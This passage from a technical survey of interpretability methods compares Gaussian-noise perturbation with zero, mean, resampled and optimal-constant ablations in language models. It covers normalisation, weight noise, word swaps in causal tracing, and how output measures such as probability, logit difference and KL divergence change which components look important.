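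Later work found that the width of these flat stretches depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed the residual stream at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured how far it moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 five-token prompts. To separate direction from size, they rotated the activation by an angle $\alpha$ towards a chosen direction and kept its length constant:

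$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a \rVert\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. Directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender, had more effect than random ones. The most sensitive direction changed the next-token probabilities about 70 times as much as the least sensitive.

They also tested equal mixtures of two concept directions. If the response depended only on a quadratic formula like those above, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions would leave the flat region at the same angle as either one. The fitted exponent was about 2.3, compared with 2 for a quadratic formula, and they found an exponent above 2 in six models. With an exponent of 2.3, a mixture of equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either one alone to leave the flat region.

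Isotropic Gaussian noise can leave the output almost unchanged even when a much shorter perturbation in the right direction would alter it, because the noise is spread across all directions. In a 1,600-dimensional state, a noise vector of length $40s$ typically has a component of size about $s$ along any one direction.

### Choosing the size of the noise

No value of $s$ suits all models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested eight models. They added Gaussian noise to every attention and MLP output at the tokens of one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. They also asked easy comprehension questions about the sentences to find the noise level at which each model stops functioning properly.

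| Model | Highest $s$ before the noise affects the model's choice | Highest $s$ before accuracy on easy questions falls below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A noise level that has no noticeable effect on Seed-OSS-36B is 35 times what Mistral-Small-24B can withstand, probably because the models' activations differ in size. Here the noise is added at every layer, so the thresholds for a single component would be higher. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with two outputs that receive noise. If nothing removed the noise, 64 independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.010 would add up to a standard deviation of 0.08 in the residual stream.

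Within one model, an experimenter can use the same $s$ for all neurons or scale it to each neuron's spread (the standard deviation of its activation over a body of text). The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose neuron A has a gradient of 1 and a spread of 4, and neuron B has a gradient of 5 and a spread of 0.5. With $s = 0.1$ for both, the root mean square changes in the output are about 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. With $s$ at a tenth of each neuron's spread, they are about 0.4 for A and 0.25 for B. Using the same $s$ ranks neurons by gradient alone, while scaling it ranks them by gradient times spread, which approximates how much the output varies as the neuron moves through its usual range.

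A good argument for scaling $s$ is that a common value can produce differences that reflect only the units in which the network stores a quantity. For example, multiplying all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 does not change the function the model computes. Yet the neuron's measured effect falls to a tenth with a common $s$, while it stays the same with a scaled one.

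Scaling the noise to each activation's spread gives little noise to a neuron that is silent on almost all text, even if that neuron is decisive on the rare prompts where it fires. The spread also depends on which text the researcher uses to measure it. Some studies instead scale by the root mean square (RMS) of the activation, which counts a constant offset as well as variation, so an activation that is always near 50 receives heavy noise even though it varies little.

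Recent experiments on whole layers mostly scale the noise by the activations' RMS or a similar measure of size. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), which studies models that pass their state through the same block repeatedly, sets the noise to a fixed multiple of each token's own RMS. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) computes one RMS over all tokens and coordinates together, so a few tokens with unusually large vectors would raise the noise for all the others.

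For a head, an experimenter can match the noise to the full covariance of the head's output, so that it is strongest along the directions in which the head normally varies. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, do this in models that process images and text, although they replace the head's output with the matched noise instead of adding to it. They score a head by how far this turns the vector that leaves the attention block:

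$$I = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(y, \tilde{y})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the clean vector and $\tilde{y}$ the perturbed one. Because the measurement stops at the same layer, they can score all heads of a layer in one batched operation without rerunning the rest of the model. But the score does not measure the effect on the model's answer. They call a head redundant if its score is more than three standard deviations below the layer's average. Scores cannot be negative, so no head can qualify in a layer where the standard deviation exceeds a third of the average.

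Noise can also be too strong. *HydraHead* (2026) recommends against adding noise to activations when ranking heads, because the noise pushes the residual stream outside the range of states the model normally produces, and later layers pass the artefact on. The easy questions used by Fornasiere and colleagues are one way to set an upper limit on the noise. Repeating the ranking at half and at twice the chosen $s$ would show how much the ranking depends on $s$. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the distribution of the perturbation among five choices that define what a score means, and ask researchers to report it. The same reasoning applies to scores for components.

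### Normalisation layers

In most transformers, each attention block and MLP first rescales the vector it takes from the residual stream. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its RMS (learned scale factors follow). A small disturbance $\delta$ to a state $x$ then becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(\delta - \frac{x^\top \delta}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x\right)$$

as *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives. The second term removes the part of the disturbance that lies along $x$. The factor in front shrinks the rest in proportion to the size of the state, so if the residual stream is ten times as large in a late layer as in an early one, the same noise has a tenth of the immediate effect there.

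A vector with two coordinates shows both effects. RMSNorm turns $(3, 4)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$, and it turns $(6, 8)$ into the same vector, so doubling the input has no effect. Adding 1 to the first coordinate of $(3, 4)$ gives $(4, 4)$, which becomes $(1, 1)$. The second output coordinate falls from 1.13 to 1 even though the second input coordinate is still 4, so noise from one neuron can spread to every coordinate that the next block receives.

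*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses "layernorm blindness" to mean that attention and MLP blocks receive no information about the length of the residual stream. The paper considers this as a possible cause of why layers tend to correct one another's contributions. Layernorm blindness cannot be the whole cause, since layers also tend to do this in models that place the normalisation differently.

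*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) adds the noise after normalisation and then normalises again. All the vectors have the same length when the noise is added, so $s$ means the same thing in every layer. The paper fixes the total precision for GPT-2 small and learns how much noise to add at each point in the network, whereas the usual experiment fixes the noise and measures its effect. The final step before the logits received the least noise, and MLP blocks generally received less than attention blocks in the same layer. Training also adjusts all the weights to keep the outputs close to the original model's, so the noise allocation describes a model that has adapted to noise and is only indirect evidence about the original GPT-2.

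Later layers can also reduce a disturbance. Chen and colleagues added noise of 0.1 to 0.5 times the RMS after the first layer of 20 language models from six families. At 0.5, the noisy vector for a typical token starts with a cosine similarity of about 0.89 to the clean one ($1/\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}$). The similarity generally recovered in later layers, but less for passages that the model had memorised word for word. They take this as a sign that specific components support memorisation. This is weak evidence, because they added noise to the whole residual stream and so could not isolate the effect of any component.

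The recovery could happen because the layers remove the noise, or because they add so much to the stream that the noise becomes a smaller share of it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested a steering vector (a fixed direction that pushes the model towards some concept) instead of noise. It found that the absolute size of the disturbance along the injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers, which dilution alone would not produce. The paper gives this damping as one reason why injections in late layers barely affect the answer. But an early injection passes through more of the damping layers, so other causes must matter too. One is that fewer layers remain to turn a late disturbance into a different answer.

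### One token or all tokens

A component produces a separate activation at every token, so the experimenter must also choose which tokens to add noise to and whether they share one draw. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to a neuron's activation at token $t$. Separate draws at each token give an average squared change of about $s^2 \sum_t g_t^2$, while one draw shared by all tokens gives about $s^2 \left(\sum_t g_t\right)^2$. If the gradients are 2 at one token and $-2$ at another, separate draws give a root mean square change of about $2.8s$, and a shared draw gives about zero because the two effects cancel.

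Adding noise at a single token locates an effect more precisely but can miss it. Noise added only at the last token of "The Space Needle is in downtown" cannot affect what the MLPs compute at "le", where Meng and colleagues found their early site. Noise at an earlier token affects the final prediction only if an attention head in a later layer carries it to the last token, so noise on a last-layer MLP at any token but the last has no effect on the predicted next word.

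Recent studies add noise to different layers and tokens depending on their purpose. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (2026), which aims to make generated Arabic children's stories more varied, adds Gaussian noise to the attention output of selected layers only at the newest token, leaving the model's stored information about earlier tokens intact. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes adding the same vector, scaled to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, to every token of one sentence in the 64-layer OLMo 3 32B. Fornasiere and colleagues varied the length of the perturbed sentence from 3 to 23 tokens. The models' accuracy in picking out the noisy sentence levelled off at about 15 tokens, but most models reached 90% with only 3. Restricting the noise to the first third of the layers gave slightly better accuracy than using every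 layer.

### Noise on weights

Adding noise to a model's weights differs from adding it to activations. A neuron multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by weights $w_j$ and sums the products. Independent noise of standard deviation $s$ on each weight changes that sum by a random amount with standard deviation $s\lVert x \rVert$, so the size of the change depends on the prompt and is zero when the inputs are zero. The model also uses the same weights at every token, so one draw of noise affects every position. With activation noise, the experimenter sets the size directly and can confine the noise to one token.

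Changing a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result whatever the input, is the same as adding the same number to an activation at every token. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, used this to imitate a collection of slightly different models. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they added uniform noise between 0 and 0.07 to the MLP activations of layers 20 to 32, using the same draw in every layer because independent draws might cancel out. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and used disagreement among the answers to predict which would be wrong. The noise raised the quality of these predictions from 71.6 to 76.1, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The noise has a mean of 0.035, so the first-order term does not average out, whereas it does for Gaussian noise centred on zero.

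Weight noise is also less efficient than activation noise for estimating a gradient. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) studied training networks with random perturbations. They proved that perturbing activations instead of weights reduces the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor equal to the number of inputs to each neuron. For example, a neuron with 768 inputs has 768 weights to perturb, but these weights produce a single sum that can be perturbed directly.

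The largest recent experiment of this kind perturbs weights. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) had the image-and-text model LLaVA 1.6 name pictures while they multiplied its weights by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta$ drawn from a Gaussian. They tested 40 layers, ten proportions of units per layer, ten noise levels, 185 pictures and 50 random seeds, for about 37 million naming attempts. They preferred Gaussian noise to zeroing because they could increase it gradually and apply it one layer at a time. The noise levels ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. If these are standard deviations of $\eta$, between 18% and 31% of the perturbed weights change sign, so the noise is far too large for the small-noise formulas.

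The purpose was to compare the model's errors with those of 88 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. For six of eight response types, the model and the patients tended to have trouble with the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The match was closest when the noise was added to layer 22. The layer where noise best reproduces the patients' errors need not be the one that matters most for naming pictures.

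## Gaussian noise compared with other replacement values

An experimenter can overwrite an activation instead of adding noise to it. The usual replacements are zero, the component's mean activation, its activation on another prompt, or a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. The choice can change a component's measured effect several-fold, because these replacements remove different information and can also add false information.

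### Removing information and adding false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement value can damage a model's answer. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed, while spoofing gives those layers false information. The false information may make later layers respond as they would to a different prompt, or it may conflict with what other components carry and produce a state that never occurred in training. To measure how much a component contributes, a researcher should count only the damage from deletion.

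Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on 80% of prompts and 15 on the rest, and the model answers "yes" when the activation is between 4 and 6 and "no" otherwise. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the difference between the two groups of prompts, so deletion alone changes the answer on 20% of prompts, even with the best constant, such as 5. Setting the activation to zero makes the model always answer "no", which changes the answer on 80% of prompts, and the extra 60 percentage points come from spoofing. The mean, 7, has the same effect, although it lies between the neuron's two normal values.

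Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes the answer on about 25% of prompts. Whether the original value was 5 or 15 can still be determined almost perfectly from the noisy value, so hardly any of these changes come from deleting information. Li and Janson call noise a partial ablation because the new value still depends on the original, whereas in a total ablation it is independent of the current prompt.

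| Replacement | Information removed | False information it may add | What to prepare | Answers changed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plus noise | part of what the activation carries | values the component never takes | a noise level | 25% |
| Zero | everything, including the component's constant average | zero may be far from any normal value | nothing | 80% |
| Mean | everything that varies between prompts | an in-between value that may never occur | an average over a set of prompts | 80% |
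| Value on a random prompt | everything specific to the current prompt | details of the other prompt | a set of prompts | 32% |
| Value on a matched prompt | only what differs between the two prompts | the other prompt's answer | a partner for every prompt | depends on the pairs |
| Optimal constant | everything that varies between prompts | as little as a constant allows | an optimisation over a set of prompts | 20% |

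### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero is the easiest value to use, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has no special meaning for an activation. Any activation is the sum of its average over some set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that replacing an activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. That paper uses zero to find out what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

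A head's mean output depends on the prompts used to compute it. The mean over sentences about John and Mary still carries the information that a name should come next, because that is true of every sentence. Replacing the head's output with the mean over general text removes that information too, so it tests a broader function.

Replacing activations with zero or with the mean sometimes gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data.

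*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy caused by replacing activations with zeros and with means across several models. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations are little evidence that zeros and means are interchangeable, because the experiment used one mean for all units in all layers, and in those five families it was about 0.0001 or smaller, which made the two interventions practically the same. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero, and the choice between zeros and means mattered in that model.

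The choice of replacement value also matters more when an experimenter replaces more of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and identified the components behind individual predictions. Replacing only those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for values from other inputs. Replacing everything except those components preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively.

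Oskin's explanation is that most of what a model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes these negative contributions, so the predicted token's logit can be higher than in the intact model. The 33% therefore makes the circuit look better than it is, and does not show that the circuit is nearly sufficient.

### The constant that minimises expected loss

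Li and Janson's alternative is to search for the constant that damages the model's predictions least. For a component $n$, optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_x\Big[\ell\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid do(n \leftarrow a)),\ \mathcal{M}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the altered predictions move away from the original ones, and the average runs over prompts $x$ for the task under study. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

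No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Resampling, for example, gives the average loss over many possible constants, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Like any other total ablation, the optimal constant carries no information about the current prompt, so any extra loss under another total ablation must come from spoofing.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the median attention head or MLP block's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zeros, 18% of its loss with resampled values and 33% of its loss with means. Most of the loss from zeroing a head in this task may therefore be damage done by the zero itself. Li and Janson also ranked the components using prompts in which random new names replaced the original ones. That ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83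 with the rankings from means and resampled values, and 0.590 with the ranking from zeros.

Optimal ablation can underestimate a component's importance because the constant can encode information that all the prompts share, though nothing specific to an individual prompt. If every prompt had the answer "Paris", the optimisation could find a constant that pushes the model towards "Paris", and a component that normally supplies the answer would look unimportant. Using a varied set of prompts reduces this risk.

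Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The correct token had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored outputs from the clean run and measured what share of the lost probability returned.

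| Restored at the last token of the prompt | Recovery after noise | Recovery after the optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers 30 to 34 | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Windows of five attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant, the peak is about 25 times the level in the middle layers, compared with only about 3 times with noise. The peak falls where Meng and colleagues found their strongest attention effect, so here the constant made the peak stand out more without moving it. The constant also revealed the effects of single layers, with attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% alone.

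Li and Janson fitted the constant to make restoration recover as much probability as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The fitting cannot explain why restoring the middle layers recovered less probability with the constant than with noise. This lower recovery is therefore better evidence than the higher peak that noise spreads small effects over layers that contribute little.

A benchmark can also favour one replacement value over another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used the same gradient method with different replacement values to find circuits, and scored how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full model's (0 is perfect). For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the score was 0.03 with values from matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the benchmark tested all the circuits with matched prompts, and Mueller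 and colleagues expected this to favour circuits found the same way. Li and Janson tested each circuit with the replacement value used to find it, and optimal constants gave better results. Among circuits with 1,000 connections between components, the best one found with optimal constants had 32% lower loss than the best one found with matched prompts.

### Noise and word swaps in the same experiments

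In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with word swaps on several tasks. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts, with the same number of tokens but different answers within each pair. They corrupted the subject either with the noise used in causal tracing or by swapping in the other prompt's subject. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

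The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but that peak almost disappeared under swaps. The highest value under noise was two to five times the highest under swaps across different numbers of restored layers, whether the effect was measured in probabilities or logit differences.

This gap does not show which method is right. Swapping the subject removes the original information and also adds false information. When an experimenter restores the MLP outputs for the Eiffel Tower in a run about the Colosseum, the rest of the model still contains evidence for "Rome", which the restored outputs have to outweigh. Noise does not add evidence for a specific wrong answer. The smaller peak under swaps could therefore reflect this competing evidence rather than a smaller contribution from the MLPs.

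Noise does not always give the higher peak. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J on arithmetic, with two solved examples before each problem, and restored single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

On indirect object identification, they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the swap turns the second "John" into "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the logit difference as the output measure, they detected the following heads from the known circuit:

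| Type of head | Function in the circuit | Detected after swaps | Detected after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | copy the right name to the end | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | lower the right name's score | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | steer name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | detect that a name occurs twice | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
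| Induction | detect the repetition by another route | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The counts differ for only one type of head, and both methods missed two of the three name movers. The results differed more when probability was the output measure, and Gaussian noise then detected no name movers.

The choice of which words to corrupt can matter more than the method of corrupting them. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of both names and kept the logit difference as the metric, noise and swaps detected the same five heads: all three name movers and both negative name movers. Neither method detected any S-inhibition heads.

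Noise did worse on a task about years. The prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 45. Swaps detected heads that earlier studies had found by more elaborate methods. Noise detected a mostly different set, and its effects were not strongly concentrated anywhere on the map. Results were also erratic when the task was to complete documentation for Python code, although both methods highlighted the two heads that supply the answer.

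### States the model never met in training

Zhang and Nanda suspect that part of the disagreement arises because noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training, since a heavily noised embedding matches no word. A swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence, so every activation in its corrupted run is one that the model could produce in normal use.

Gaussian noise has to be large because it is added to the original embedding instead of replacing it. In GPT-2 XL, two unrelated embeddings are typically about 2.5 apart ($\sqrt{2}$ times their distance from the average embedding), and swapping one for the other removes the original name completely. The standard noise in causal tracing moves an embedding about twice that distance. Noise a third as strong as the standard barely affected the answer.

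Zhang and Nanda offer three observations, which they call tentative evidence. One concerns a duplicate-token head in the first layer. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second mention of the name to the first and helps the model answer correctly. With noise, its measured effect was negative, as if it hurt performance, but this did not happen with swaps. The head reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

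The second observation concerns the name movers, which gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name on 500 clean prompts. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the two names reversed. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise disrupts the heads' internal mechanism as well as removing information. But one would also expect intact heads to split their attention evenly if they no longer received any signal about which name occurs twice. An ordinary sentence with a third name in the second clause, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", would be a useful control. If the name movers split their attention there too, the split under noise would not be a sign of damage.

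The strongest evidence comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads, whose output largely determines where the name movers attend. Recovery is measured on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. Restoring these heads recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, and after noise the name movers' attention did not return to normal. The gap in raw logit difference is probably larger, because a swapped prompt favours the other name about as strongly as the clean prompt favours the right one. Full recovery after a swap therefore covers about twice the clean logit difference, whereas after noise the logit difference starts closer to zero.

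If noise had only removed the signal that these heads carry, restoring the heads should have brought back most of the answer. It did not, which suggests that corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes, as Zhang and Nanda speculate. This result does not prove that the model never produces this kind of information naturally.

They thought noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but did not claim that results obtained with it are illusory or exaggerated. They recommended swaps whenever possible, and noise when no comparable word exists or the prompts cannot be aligned token by token.

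### What a swap leaves out

A word swap reveals only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts can locate components that deal with Merkel or Biden. Components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, have about the same activations in both runs, so the exchange cannot locate them.

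Replacing activations with those from a partner prompt can be an advantage because the experimenter can choose what to vary. For "The Colosseum is in", a partner prompt about the Louvre tests how the model handles the landmark, and an Italian translation tests how it handles the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" tests which property of the landmark the model retrieves. Adding Gaussian noise to a component cannot separate the effects of landmark, language and property.

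Matched prompts take work to construct, however, and some behaviours have no natural partner. An experimenter can pair sentences about landmarks, but a long argument or fluent prose has no clear counterpart. Li and Janson add that each new task needs its own scheme for building pairs, and that the choice of scheme is subjective. A matched prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value may still carry useful information about it and make the component look less important than it is.

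### Unnatural activations in later research

Replacement values other than noise can also produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying single coordinates between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from $(1, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each value is natural on its own.

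Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of changing activations in real models: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, copying values along learned directions, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations further from natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In a small network they built to illustrate this, adding the average difference between classes A and B changes the answer from B to A, as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, the answer changes only because the addition activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class.

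Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, that were inactive on all the test prompts. They then switched the pathways off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying the successes that had. On a task about gendered pronouns, those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the ones that didn't use a hidden pathway. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to show that an intervention's result is wrong.

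In the original models, without planted pathways, standard interventions rarely seemed to succeed through unnatural pathways. At most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. But Liu and Chen's test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They also found an exception in Qwen2.5-7B. When they searched for a direction that would change the answer but excluded the most obvious ones, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task depended on neurons outside their normal range. None of their experiments used Gaussian noise, so the low rate for standard interventions is not direct evidence about causal tracing.

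Even a natural replacement can give unstable rankings if it differs greatly from the original. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the difference between a component's effect under disruption and its effect under restoration. In the earlier three-node example these effects were 10 and 6, and the difference of 4 came from the product of the input and the component. For a smooth output measure, they prove that the size of this difference is at most

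$$\lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of the output measure $\Psi$ between the runs.

Rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by disruption and by restoration had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the prompts differed by one word. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts exchanged the two names and 0.509 when every name was new. Sentences with new names are as natural as the originals, so strange inputs do not explain the weaker agreement.

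The same bound offers another explanation for why noise and swaps disagree. Standard causal tracing moves the embeddings further than a typical swap does, so a component's effect can depend more on the state of the rest of the model. Comparing noise with swaps that move the activations equally far would help separate the effect of distance from the effect of unnatural states.

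## Measuring the change in output and averaging it

After an intervention, the experimenter has to turn the change in the model's output into one number for each prompt, then combine the numbers from many prompts. Both steps can affect which components look important.

### One set of logits under five measures

Let $r$ be the right answer and $r'$ a chosen wrong one, with logits $z_r$ and $z_{r'}$. The usual output measures are the probability of the right answer $P(r)$, its logarithm $\log P(r)$, the logit difference $z_r - z_{r'}$ and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run:

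$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_j P_{\text{clean}}(j)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(j)}{P(j)}$$

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens with the clean one. It is zero when the two are identical, so a successful restoration lowers it.

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, "Paris", "Rome" and "the". On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, their logits are 5, 2 and 3. In the corrupted run, on a prompt about the Colosseum, they are 1, 5 and 3. Restoring one component in that run changes them to 3, 4 and 3.

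| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.844 | 0.016 | 0.212 | 24% |
| Log probability of "Paris" | −0.17 | −4.14 | −1.55 | 65% |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | 3 | −4 | −1 | 43% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 3.22 | 0.99 | 69% |
| Accuracy ("Paris" ranked first) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The same intervention recovers between 0 and 69% of the loss, depending on the measure. Accuracy shows no recovery because "Rome" is still the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that probability depends exponentially on the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Log probability avoids this problem while the answer is unlikely, but it barely changes once the answer is the most likely one.

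Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of that stream. A component that adds 1 to the difference therefore gets about the same score regardless of what the other components add. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that boosts every name, which helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John.

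The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. If an intervention only lowers the wrong answer, "Rome", from 5 to 3 and leaves the correct answer, "Paris", at 1, the recovery measured by logit difference is 29%, although "Paris" has a probability of just 6%. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this. The measure also needs a sensible wrong answer. Gaussian noise does not provide one, so Zhang and Nanda took it from the matching swapped prompt. Kramár and colleagues used log probability instead, and note that the alternative answer may mean little when a prompt has several plausible continuations.

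Two measures can disagree about the direction of an effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied small language models that have to infer a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. In one setting, removing 11 heads from Pythia-410M lowered the log probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.14 on average, yet accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. A small shift affects accuracy if it changes the model's answer, while a large shift on a prompt that the model gets wrong either way affects only the average. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes very little computation compared with running the model.

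### Probability and the early site

Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed experimentally how much the measure matters in causal tracing. They extended their factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL from the last subject token to every token and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
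|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token stands out when the effect is measured in probability, as Meng and colleagues had reported. When the effect is measured in logit difference, the token leads only slightly after a swap and falls behind after noise. Some of this early site's prominence therefore comes from using probabilities, which exaggerate the strongest effects. The ratios may also depend on how many middle tokens the subjects have, so a value of 1 is not a meaningful dividing line. This problem does not apply to the gap between the two measures, because both use the same prompts.

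### Harmful components and probabilities near zero

GPT-2 small's two negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero). Restoring either head should make the correct name from the original prompt less likely. After Zhang and Nanda's word swap, that name had an average probability of 0.03. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so restoring a head could lower this average by at most 0.03.

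The average effect over heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the two-standard-deviation rule puts the lower threshold at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was not detected. To cross the threshold, it would have had to lower the average probability to 0.003. After Gaussian noise, the name still had a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and both heads were detected using probability.

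Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the original name's probability to 0.0005. Measuring probability then revealed neither harmful head, while measuring the logit difference, which has no lower limit, still revealed both.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Let $I_m$ be a component's effect on prompt $m$, out of $M$ prompts. The experimenter can average the effects in three ways:

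$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m I_m, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |I_m|, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m I_m^2$$

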